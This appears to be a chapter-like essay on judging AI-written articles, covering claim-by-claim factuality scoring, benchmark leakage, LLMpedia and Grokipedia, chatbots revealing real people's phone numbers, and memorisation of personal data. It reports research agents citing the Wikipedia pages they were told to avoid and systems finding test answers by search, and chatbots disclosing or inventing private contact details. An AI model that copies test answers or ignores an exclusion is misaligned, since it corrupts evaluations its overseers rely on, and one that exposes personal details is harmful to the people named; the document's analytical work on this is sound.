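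If the press office asked for an article based only on its files, the Ebro sentence counts as unfaithful even if it is true. If the office only asked the model not to contradict the files, the sentence is acceptable. A tester has to choose between these standards before counting unfaithful sentences. The example below uses the stricter one.

### Scoring an article claim by claim

To score a long article, a model splits it into short claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. A program gathers evidence, such as the supplied documents, an encyclopedia or web pages, and a model checks each claim against it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) trace this procedure to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore had two verdicts, supported and not supported. VeriScore later added a third for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. With only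 two verdicts, a wrong birth year and a correct but obscure one could both be marked not supported.

Suppose a short draft about Ruiz makes ten claims:

| Claim | The firm's files | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruiz is a bridge engineer | Supported | Supported |
| 2. She works in Zaragoza | Supported | Supported |
| 3. She became head of bridge design in October 2026 | Supported | Supported |
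| 4. Her latest bridge crosses the Ebro | Supported | Supported |
| 5. That bridge is cable-stayed | Supported | Supported |
| 6. Cable-stayed bridges hang from straight cables | Supported | Supported |
| 7. The Ebro is 930 kilometres long | Silent | Supported |
| 8. Her bridge opened in 2024 | Supported | Refuted |
| 9. She won the prize in 2017 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 10. She took two months of medical leave | Supported | Silent |

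With $N$ claims, of which the evidence supports $n_s$ and refutes $n_r$, Saeed and Razniewski calculate

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{n_s}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r}$$

The files support eight of the ten claims, so the draft is 80% faithful. Public evidence supports seven and refutes two, which gives a true rate of 70% and a precision of 7/9, or 78%. Precision is higher because it excludes the claim about medical leave, which is true but which an outside tester can't confirm. Only six claims pass both checks.

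A draft of one correct sentence would have a precision of 100%, so testers also measure coverage, the share of the facts in a reference text that the article states. If a careful human article about Ruiz contained 20 facts and the draft got six of them right, its coverage would be 30%. All these scores depend on how the model splits the text into claims. If it divided the first claim into "Ruiz is an engineer" and "Ruiz designs bridges", the draft would be 9/11, or 82%, faithful, even though its text was the same. A wrong opening date also counts as much as a false statement about someone's health.

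### How the answer can reach the system

Answer leakage happens when the system being tested gets the test's reference text, either from its training data or through a search during the test. The score then partly measures access to that text. This is a problem for anyone who uses the score to predict how the system will do on a subject such as Ruiz, who has no encyclopedia entry. The press office may not mind if it only wants a correct article.

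*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage through search. In the mildest, web addresses in the search results reveal the name of the test or the number of a question. In the second, the system finds material such as the article the testers used to write the question. In the worst, it finds the question with its answer and only has to copy it. If the task is to write an encyclopedia article and the reference is an existing one, opening that page gives the system both the background material and the answer.

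Training a model on test questions doesn't always raise its score. Wei and colleagues found with WinoGrande that such a model can do worse when the same questions appear in a different form.

### Comparing generated articles with new Wikipedia pages

One way to reduce leakage through training is to use references that are newer than the models. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with every English Wikipedia article that appeared between 1 March and 1 December 2025. Of these, 304 had already become Good Articles, a status that Wikipedia's editors grant after a review. The study kept 100 of them that had many references and a detailed structure. The review is useful because not all of Wikipedia is careful human work. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that automated tools produced over half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian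 editions.

Deep research agents are systems that search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues asked eleven of them for articles on the same 100 subjects and told them not to use Wikipedia.

For the writing score, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each generated article with the Wikipedia article on 39 criteria drawn from Wikipedia's guidelines, and had to pick a winner on each. It agreed with human annotators on 83.6% of a sample of 390 decisions. Gemini 3 Pro's articles did best, winning on 58% of the criteria. Using one Gemini model to judge others could bias the scores.

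For the facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted a list of claims from each Wikipedia article. For each claim, it looked at the ten most relevant statements in the generated article and checked whether they agreed with it. A missing fact and a contradicted fact both score zero. A separate measure, reference accuracy, is the share of the generated statements that the cited pages support. The table gives these scores for the nine systems with usable citations, along with the share of statements that cite the very article the system was supposed to avoid:

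| System | Cites the excluded article | Coverage of Wikipedia's facts | Reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.77% | 29.21% | 28.27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.35% | 28.83% | 66.98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.74% | 30.76% | 41.68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.67% | 22.22% | 61.44% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 1.13% | 7.08% | 7.34% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.83% | 25.12% | 57.44% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 0.09% | 20.96% | 67.60% |
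| Doubao | 0.00% | 22.97% | 37.05% |
| Grok | 0.00% | 20.73% | 60.63% |

No system covered a third of Wikipedia's facts. Their other statements may still be true, because an article can contain many true facts that Wikipedia's editors left out. Reference accuracy can also be low for reasons other than model error, such as cited pages being behind a paywall.

Counting contradictions separately comes closer to measuring the difference between faithfulness to the cited pages and factual accuracy. With GPT-4.1, the LangChain system contradicted its cited pages in only 2.94% of statements but contradicted Wikipedia in 24.69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it faithfully repeated unreliable pages. That may be part of the explanation, but the system also cited very few pages, so it had little to contradict.

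Before calculating coverage, Wang and colleagues removed every statement that cited the excluded article. The three systems that cited it most often still have the three highest coverage scores. They may be better at searching. They may also have read the article and cited other pages for some of its information, which the filter wouldn't catch.

The leakage rate therefore sets only a lower limit on leakage. A system with a rate of zero may have read the excluded article without citing it, or read a copy on another website. It may also have recalled facts from its weights, which leaves no trace in the citations. Using new articles doesn't rule out recall, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to take every fact from an existing publication. The entry on parasitic ants was new in 2025, but a model could have learned about them from older publications. Coverage therefore measures a mixture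 of search and recall, although such recall isn't strictly answer leakage, because the reference text never reached the model.

The 100 articles are also now old enough that models with a cutoff in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could have trained on all of them. Wang and colleagues plan to keep adding new articles.

### Articles written from memory alone

Saeed and Razniewski took the opposite approach and removed search, so that an article can contain only what the model recalls or guesses. Their encyclopedia, LLMpedia, began with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. A model wrote an article about him and marked links to other subjects. The software removed duplicates and unsuitable topics, had the model write articles on the remaining subjects, and repeated the process with the links in those articles. GPT-5 mini produced about a million articles, and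 two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, produced about 120,000 each.

To check an article, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The software searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording couldn't influence what it found. For subjects without a Wikipedia entry, it searched a list of 133 vetted websites. A human checker agreed with 88% of 99 sampled verdicts based on Wikipedia, and agreed least often when the model had labelled a claim as refuted.

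Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from GPT-5 mini's articles. For those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. That 68.4% is more than 21 percentage points below the model's score on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A test like MMLU only covers what its designers thought to ask, whereas here the model chose the subjects and the facts.

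The true rate fell from 94% for articles one link away from Vannevar Bush to 56% for those six links away, while the share of unsettled claims rose from 4% to 43%. The share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. For 311 subjects that weren't in Wikipedia but had usable web evidence, the true rate was 57.6% and the precision was 98.3%.

The figures don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the gap is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem", meaning that the model is mostly right and the evidence covers too few of its claims. If a model invents the maiden name of an obscure chemist's mother, Wikipedia will probably not contradict it, because Wikipedia doesn't mention her. Invented claims about little-known subjects therefore tend to be classed as unsettled, and precision excludes unsettled claims. On the subjects that Wikipedia covers, the share of true claims could be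 anywhere from about 68% to 99%, even if every verdict is correct.

### An encyclopedia that started from Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, on 27 October 2025. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports Musk saying that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grokipedia therefore shows what happens outside a laboratory when the reference text, in this case Wikipedia, is also the model's main source.

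Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within days of its launch. About 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis converted passages from both encyclopedias to vectors and scored their similarity, with 1 as the highest score. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77.

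Some articles without the notice were also copied from Wikipedia. Grokipedia's page on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because two writers are unlikely to make it independently. Wikipedia was Grokipedia's most important source, but only 445 of Grokipedia's citations, or about one in 100,000, pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

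In November 2025, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects. It used TF-IDF cosine, which measures how far two texts share the same words on a scale from 0 to 1, with extra weight for distinctive words. The average was 0.684, but the articles fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and one very different from it.

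Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, looked at which articles Grok had rewritten. After controlling for other factors, they found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles with many references and recent editing disputes, and less likely to rewrite widely read ones. However, they counted every article with the adaptation notice as unchanged and every other article as rewritten. The power station page shows that articles without the notice are not always rewritten, and Triedman and Mantzarlis saw logs of Grok's changes on articles that had it.

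The two encyclopedias also cite different kinds of sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) now includes an update with 1,000 pairs of articles from September 2026. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. News reports made up 30.9% of Grokipedia's citations and 43.5% of Wikipedia's. The share of academic work was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia.

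Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's, which seems to contradict the finding about academic work. But they classified websites, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified individual works. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the newer study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, where one has to look at the book itself to tell whether it is academic. The studies also cover different articles and different versions of Grokipedia.

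The type of source doesn't show whether a sentence is true, or even whether the source supports it. Tuquero found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. The citation led to a list of Canadian indie rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive. The article on Monday had the opposite fault. It matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but had dropped all 22 references, so its statements were as accurate as Wikipedia's and much harder to check. (Tuquero's own article later needed a correction, because it had wrongly accused Grokipedia of an error about the Nobel Prize ceremony.)

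The subject of a biography can sometimes catch mistakes that no public source would reveal. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. He classed only seven of the 32 as inventions. A second Grokipedia article confused Adair, a journalism professor, with a baseball player of the same name and said he had spent 19 years in the minor leagues. Such a mistake can pass a check for faithfulness to sources, because each detail may match a real source about a different Bill Adair.

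Articles can also become wrong after publication. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested corrections in April 2026. Adair says that updates resumed in late September. An accuracy score therefore needs a date for both the article and the evidence.

### Whether closeness to Wikipedia shows accuracy

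An exact copy of a Wikipedia article would get a perfect score in a test that uses Wikipedia as the reference. One might therefore expect Grokipedia to do better on such a test than articles written from memory. Saeed and Razniewski compared the two on 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects, using Grokipedia's articles as they stood on 24 February 2026:

| Measure | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
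| Claims that Wikipedia supports | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Claims that Wikipedia refutes | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Claims that the vetted websites support | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| TF-IDF cosine with Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

LLMpedia's articles shared far less of Wikipedia's wording, but Wikipedia supported more of their claims. Saeed and Razniewski call Grokipedia's position a "retrieval trap", in which text stays close to a good source without being as reliable. (Their cosine for Grokipedia is lower than Yasseri and Mohammadi's 0.684, which may be due to the choice of articles, the method of calculation or changes to Grokipedia in the meantime. Mehdizadeh and colleagues say that its newer versions seem to depend less on Wikipedia's text.)

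The comparison supports only the narrow conclusion that similar wording doesn't guarantee accuracy. Changing one digit in a copied article makes it wrong but barely changes its similarity to the original. The comparison doesn't show that writing from memory is safer than writing from documents. The encyclopedias come from different models, and Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so checking at most ten claims per article covers a smaller part of each one. LLMpedia's different wording also doesn't make it independent of Wikipedia, since GPT-5 mini may well have learned Wikipedia's facts in training.

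The 86% is also a useful baseline. If a system with documents scores the same on famous subjects, that doesn't show the documents helped, since a small model reached 86% without any. A fair test of such a system would run the same model with and without the documents and report both scores.

### Keeping the answer away from the system

Testers have several ways to limit what the model can recall or look up, each of which changes the task:

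- **Choosing subjects from after the cutoff.** This prevents recall of the events themselves, but it works only until developers train newer models. It also does nothing against search, and a new page may describe old facts. Suitable subjects are scarce as well, since nine months of new Wikipedia articles yielded only 304 Good Articles.
- **Inventing the subject.** A tester can make up an engineer and write all the documents about her, so that neither the weights nor the web contains the answers. Lucky guesses remain possible. The documents are then the only standard of truth, so the test measures faithfulness and can't detect a model that repeats a real newspaper's mistake. It may also underrate a model's accuracy on real subjects, where memory helps, as the fictitious documents in *MemoReason* suggested. Once the tester publishes the documents, later models may train on them.
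- **Altering real documents.** This can expose recall, but it marks a model down for giving the true date. The result also depends on how carefully the tester makes the change, as Abbas and colleagues found when the old dates remained in titles.
- **Blocking pages.** Software that refuses to fetch a page is more reliable than an instruction, as the Wiki Live Challenge showed. It can still miss copies. A block on Wikipedia's address, for example, leaves Grokipedia open, where some of the same text appears word for word. Blocking also has no effect on the weights, and it takes away a source that the system would have in normal use.

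For an article like the one about Ruiz, the press office could combine two of these methods. Her promotion in October 2026 is too recent for the model to recall, so the office could use it to test whether the model reads the press release correctly. The office could also change the bridge's opening date in the profile and see whether the model uses the altered date. Neither test would show whether the original profile was right, so the office would have to check that with the people who built the bridge.

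## Personal details: remembered, looked up or guessed

A reader can't tell from Ana Ruiz's email address alone whether the model remembered it or built it from a pattern. The same is true of phone numbers and home addresses, and in 2026 several people discovered that chatbots were giving out theirs.

### The reports of May 2026

On 13 May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Novak's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) retells one of Guo's cases, in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer service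 calls after Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave out his number.

Novak, a reporter at Gizmodo, then asked five chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave him an old home address and a number that he'd had for many years before he moved to Australia. Both were in a PDF of a public records request that he had sent to a US regulator in 2016. When he asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave him the number of a different Matt Novak, who lives near Los Angeles.

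A chatbot can produce a real person's number in several ways, and the number alone doesn't show which one happened:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the number | With search off, the model gives it far more readily than similar numbers it has never seen |
| The system found it by live search | The log shows that the system opened a page with the number before it answered |
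| The model invented it, and it happens to be real | Neither the training data nor any fetched page contains the number |
| The model attached it to the wrong name | A page or training text lists the number under someone else |

A number with the wrong name attached can still come from memory or from a search, so that explanation doesn't exclude the others.

Novak's result suggests that ChatGPT found the number through live search, although he says people assume such numbers come from training data. He describes ChatGPT as willing to do the search, and a model probably wouldn't memorise an obscure PDF that occurs once or twice in its training data. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have invented the number, because the number and the address both match the same document. However, Novak identified the PDF by its contents, so a log of the pages ChatGPT opened would be needed to settle whether the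 number came from search. Repeating the request with search off would show whether the model can also recall it.

The second number belonged to a real Matt Novak in California, so ChatGPT may have read it correctly on a page about him. The answer fit the request as worded, but he was not the intended Matt Novak.

In the Israeli developer's case, the number was also attached to the wrong name, since the callers were trying to reach a company. Novak's account does not show whether Gemini recalled the number, looked it up or invented it.

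### One number for many businesses

*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls and messages between August and October that were meant for businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. Other people asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to take a car for cleaning. When Fernando could confirm where people had got his number, it was usually from Gemini Flash, one of Google's models. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

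Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects a company had it before him. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks it may have appeared on business pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests the models may have generated it without any such page, because the digits models produce aren't perfectly random. Google also said the number might be a hallucination. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

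Some arithmetic shows why Hernández-Orallo's point matters. A Spanish mobile number has nine digits, and most begin with 6, which leaves eight to guess. If a model chose these at random, a particular number would come up on average once in 100 million attempts, so eight misdirected contacts would take about 800 million invented numbers. But if the model favoured certain digits and gave Fernando's digit a probability of 0.5 at each of the eight places, his number would come up on average once in 256 attempts.

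An earlier owner of the number would explain how it got into the training data, but not why the models gave it for a pharmacy, a restaurant and a bike shop. The ChatGPT episode is some evidence for a common source, since otherwise models from two companies would both have to tend to produce the same digits. But it is only one episode, and the two companies probably train on much of the same web text. The failed search makes it less likely that the number is on a current public page, but it could have been on one that no longer exists.

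Google could check which pages Gemini opened in those conversations and search the model's training data for the number. It could also turn search off and ask the model for the numbers of businesses that don't exist. If Fernando's number came up often, the model couldn't be repeating listings for those businesses, though it might still have learned the digits from another listing.

Rueda (2026) describes in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* how an old listing in the training data could lead to such answers. But Elia (2026) points out in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that nobody has established why the models gave this number. It is too early to count the case as memorisation.

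Rueda also quotes Petrini on cases in which Google's AI summaries showed false customer service numbers that scammers had planted online. In such cases, the system may have copied the number accurately from a fraudulent page. Removing personal data from the model's training data wouldn't prevent that.

### Telling memory from a pattern

Ruiz's email address follows the firm's usual first-name-and-surname form, so the model may not have needed to remember it. The press office can test this by replacing her name in the files with an invented colleague's. If the new draft includes an address of the same form for the invented colleague, the model can build such addresses without having seen them.

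The office can also change the press officer's address to use only an initial before the surname. If Ruiz's address changes in the same way, the model is following the pattern. If her address keeps her full first name, it becomes more likely that the model is recalling it, but the model may just be using a common company format.

An address that broke the pattern would be much better evidence of recall. Suppose the firm already had another Ana Ruiz, so it put the number 47 after the engineer's surname in her address. If the model wrote the 47 and none of the files or fetched pages contained it, the model very probably recalled the address.

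Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, build this reasoning into a measurement. They argue that a model's success in producing a personal detail counts as evidence of memorisation only if the prompt doesn't already give most of it away. They call the method cue-resistant memorisation, a cue being any part of the prompt that reveals part of the detail. For a detail $s$ and a prompt $p$, they calculate the overlap as

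$$c(s,p) = \frac{\operatorname{LCS}(\nu(s), \nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}$$

The function $\nu$ converts text to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits. For phone numbers, it keeps only the digits. LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two texts share, and the denominator is the length of the detail. An overlap of 1 means the prompt contains the whole detail.

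For an email address, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @, $\ell$, and for the domain without its ending, $d$. They then average the two, giving the longer part more weight:

$$c_{\text{email}} = \frac{n_\ell \, c_\ell + n_d \, c_d}{n_\ell + n_d}$$

Here $c_\ell$ and $c_d$ are the overlaps of the two parts, and $n_\ell$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of letters and digits in them.

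Ruiz's name has seven letters. Suppose that the firm's domain has eleven, and that two neighbouring letters of it also occur together in her name. The table compares her address with one that uses a six-digit staff number instead of a name, assuming that the prompt contains none of those digits:

| Form of the address | What the prompt contains | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First name and surname | Her name and a colleague's address | (7 + 11)/18 = 1.00 |
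| First name and surname | Only her name | (7 + 2)/18 = 0.50 |
| Staff number | Her name and a colleague's address | (0 + 11)/17 = 0.65 |
| Staff number | Only her name | (0 + 2)/17 = 0.12 |

A *hit* is a test in which the model produces the detail exactly. To find out how many hits remain when the prompt gives little away, Luo and colleagues choose a threshold $\tau$ and ignore every test at or above it:

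$$HR(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of hits with } c < \tau}{\text{number of tests with } c < \tau}$$

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 addresses and gets 12 hits, a raw hit rate of 1.2%. If 600 of the addresses have an overlap below 0.5 and only one of those is a hit, the restricted rate is 1/600, or 0.17%.

Luo and colleagues describe low overlap as a necessary condition for a valid test, but the staff number example suggests that this is too strict. When the prompt includes a colleague's address, the overlap is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes the test. Yet the prompt contains no information about the six digits, and a model that produced them would almost certainly have memorised them. Low overlap also doesn't rule out guessing, because a model can guess a common address, such as one that begins with "info", without help from the prompt.

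### Results in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three mGPT models trained on a public collection of web pages in many languages. They extracted names and the associated email addresses and phone numbers from this collection, across 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens preceding a detail in the original text and checked whether the model's next 15 tokens contained that detail.

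| Model size | Detail | Hits | Hit rate | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion weights | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion weights | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion weights | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million weights | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
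| 560 million weights | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The hit rate fell to nearly zero in every language when the tests were limited to those with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers were easy to guess because the prompt included a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. Half of the largest model's phone-number hits were in French, where the collection contained many such near-duplicates.

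High overlap among the hits doesn't rule out memory, since a model could have memorised an address that was also easy to guess. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 16,826 examples whose email addresses weren't in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models produced the unseen details about as often as those from training, which is good evidence that most of the hits didn't depend on memory.

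They also gave the models a person's name, sometimes with one other contact detail, but without the original text. The largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a hit rate of 0.06%. About 80% of the correct addresses across the models were Gmail addresses, usually ones that closely followed the person's name. The largest model produced only three of its 172 when it was also given the original text. If it had stored these addresses, it should have produced many more of them with that text.

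A few hits are harder to explain as guesses. The largest model produced one English phone number at an overlap of 0.20, one Swedish phone number at 0.33 and one Belarusian email address at 0. Unless these were placeholders or other predictable strings, the model had probably memorised them. They hardly affect the average, so a model with a low average can still expose some people's details.

In another test, the models received generic requests that named nobody. Of the phone numbers the largest model generated, 2,074 (0.28%) were real. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible. The rate is negligible, but a popular chatbot answers far more requests than any experiment includes, and Fernando's case shows what can follow from a few wrong answers. The figure also doesn't show how many of the real numbers were memorised and how many matched by chance. Estimating that would require a comparison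 with random numbers in the same national formats, some of which would also be real.

### Why another study found a larger leak

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, report much higher rates. They tested three English-language models on 3,333 email addresses from the archive of Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails are public and formed part of the models' training data. They gave each model the original text before an address and let it generate 100 tokens. The table shows the share of the email addresses each model generated that were correct:

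| Original text supplied | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3.4% | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| 100 tokens | 5.1% | 8.3% | 16.2% |
| 200 tokens | 6.2% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

GPT-J averaged about 16% for emails and 4% for phone numbers, both taken from ordinary web pages. With 100 tokens of text, it scored 16.2%, fifteen times the 1.08% Luo and colleagues found with prompts of the same length. Model size can't explain the difference, because GPT-J has fewer than half as many weights as the largest mGPT model.

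The choice of text probably explains much of it. A company's email archive repeats the same addresses many times, and repetition increases memorisation. The archive also gives a model many chances to learn how the company forms its addresses, and the prompts often contain the names it needs. The mGPT models learned from web pages in dozens of languages, where most individual addresses are presumably rare.

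The studies also count differently. Ruzzetti and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for the address to appear, compared with 15 in the other study, and divided the number of correct addresses by the number the model generated. With 100 tokens of text, GPT-J got 476 addresses right, which is 16.2% of the 2,932 it generated but 14.3% of the 3,333 it could have produced.

Luo and colleagues repeated the Enron test on GPT-J and got 333 hits. They give the hit rate as 0.95%, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They also report 28 hits from names alone, a rate of 0.21%, which is consistent with testing 3,333 addresses with four prompts each. If they used the same 3,333 addresses with the original text, 333 hits would be a rate of 10%, and the two studies' results would be much closer than they seem.

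The remaining disagreement is about what the hits mean. In the repeated test, the average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. Overlap still helped, but the difference was smaller than in the mGPT models, so memory may have played a larger part. Ruzzetti and colleagues didn't control for overlap, so their 16% combines remembered addresses with guessed ones. It is still a useful measure of what someone who already has the preceding text could obtain.

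The press office has no such text about Ruiz, so its situation is closer to tests that supply only a name. In both studies, those tests rarely succeeded. Even with GPT-J, Ruzzetti and colleagues obtained at most 68 addresses from such prompts.

### What current chatbots do

All of these models are years older than the chatbots in the phone number cases, and in the experiments they could only continue a text. Current systems can search the web, and their developers train them to refuse some requests. Their weights may hold more personal data than those of the older models, or less. Larger models memorise a text after fewer copies, as Wei and colleagues found, but more training data weakens the effect of each copy. The rates for GPT-J and mGPT therefore can't be assumed to apply to current systems.

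In Novak's test in May 2026, Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his phone number. Grok recognised that he was asking for his own number. Claude still refused after he said that Matt Novak had given him the number and he had forgotten it. Perplexity did give out his username on Signal, a messaging service, and Gemini referred him to email addresses he had made public.

When Novak instead gave Gemini his number and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him. He gives that number out freely, so the answer did him no harm, but it shows that a system may identify a person from a number. The refusals don't show that the models lacked the information.

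Fernando's calls began three months after these tests, so the refusals in May didn't keep private numbers out of later answers. His callers were looking for businesses, so a safeguard that detects requests about named individuals would not have blocked their requests.

One reporter's test and a handful of complaints aren't enough to establish how often AI systems leak personal details. Researchers would need to test current systems on many people, from the famous to the obscure, with search on and off. They would also need to include invented people as controls and record every page the systems opened.

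### Details that no document states

A model can also infer personal details that appear in none of its documents. Suppose the newspaper profile says that Ruiz finished a six-year engineering degree in 2004. Students usually start at 18, so the model may write that she is 46. If that is correct, a reader might wrongly assume that the model found her date of birth.

A model can also infer more sensitive details. Suppose the press office removes the personnel note that states Ruiz had been ill but leaves in a project schedule. The schedule shows that a colleague ran all of her projects in July and August and that Ruiz returned on reduced hours in September. A model could still infer the illness and write that she was "back after a health problem".

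Chatbots can also infer personal details from material that users supply. Reed (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini Prompt Test Reveals Hidden Personal Clues*, reports a test in which the two chatbots inferred income, health and psychological traits from past chats. A system that reads earlier conversations can do this without having memorised anything about the user.

A correct guess can harm the person it describes as much as a remembered fact. If Ruiz's clients learn from the firm's website that she has been ill, it makes no difference to her whether the model read it, recalled it or worked it out. Readers can't tell that the sentence was a guess, so they may believe it even when it is wrong. Suppose that 60 of every 100 engineers with a schedule like hers had been ill, and the other 40 had been on parental leave or working elsewhere. A model that always inferred illness would reveal the illnesses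 of 60 people and spread a false rumour about 40.

A wrong guess can also expose other people. One of the messages Fernando received was from a woman asking about a gynaecological treatment, and it showed her name and profile picture. The models may have had no information about her, but she disclosed it to a stranger herself because she trusted the number.

The remedy for a disclosed address depends on how the system got it. If the model memorised the address, its developer can try to remove it from the training data or the weights. If the system found it on a web page, the owner can take the page down, or the developer can stop the system from opening it. If the model guessed the address, there is no stored copy to delete. The developer could block that address, but the model could still construct other people's from the same pattern. Luo and colleagues make a related criticism of methods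 that edit leaked details out of a model without first checking whether it had memorised them.

It is simpler for the press office to compare every contact detail and every statement about health, family or age with a short file of facts that Ruiz has approved, and to cut whatever isn't in the file before publishing. This catches unapproved details whether they were remembered, looked up or guessed, so the office doesn't have to work out which. Software can reliably check an email address, but a person should read the rest, because a phrase like "after a difficult summer" can reveal an illness without mentioning health.

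## Why information that can be found may still be private

Ana Ruiz's home address isn't in the press office's file of approved facts, so a careful editor would cut it from the article. A colleague might object that the system found the address in a public property register, where anyone else could find it too. Written out in full, this argument from publicity has three premises and a conclusion:

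1. Ruiz's address is publicly available.
2. Repeating publicly available information reveals nothing new.
3. An article that reveals nothing new can't leak anything.
4. So the article doesn't leak her address.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. People who argue this way usually leave the third premise unstated, although it assumes a particular theory of what counts as a leak.

### Testing the premises on the address

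The address is available in the sense that someone who goes looking for it can find it. (The example assumes a register open to everyone. Spain's mortgage law opens the real one to people with a known interest in the property, so even a "public" register can come with conditions.)

The second premise is true only in a stronger sense of "available", which is that readers already have the address. Suppose 5,000 people read the article, and five of them had already looked Ruiz up in the register. The other 4,995 learn her address from the article. The article also adds the claim that Ruiz lives in the flat. The model had to infer this, because a property register shows who owns a flat, not who lives in it.

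The third premise fails because a leak depends on who receives the information and on what terms. If Ruiz tells her doctor about an illness that nobody else knows of, nothing leaks, even though the information is new to the doctor. If Ruiz later tells a friend, and the doctor's receptionist then mentions the illness to that friend, the friend learns nothing new, but the receptionist has still broken a confidence.

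### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory to explain how surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public places. Most people feel there is a difference between other shoppers seeing what is in your trolley and a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, recording it. On the usual view, you can't complain about the broker because other shoppers can already see the contents. Her theory is meant to explain how the two cases differ.

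Privacy in this theory is the appropriate flow of information, which is quite different from secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow by five parameters:

- the **sender**, who passes the information on;
- the **recipient**, who gets it;
- the **subject**, whom it is about;
- the **type of information**, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a vote;
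- the **transmission principle**, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment or because a law requires it.

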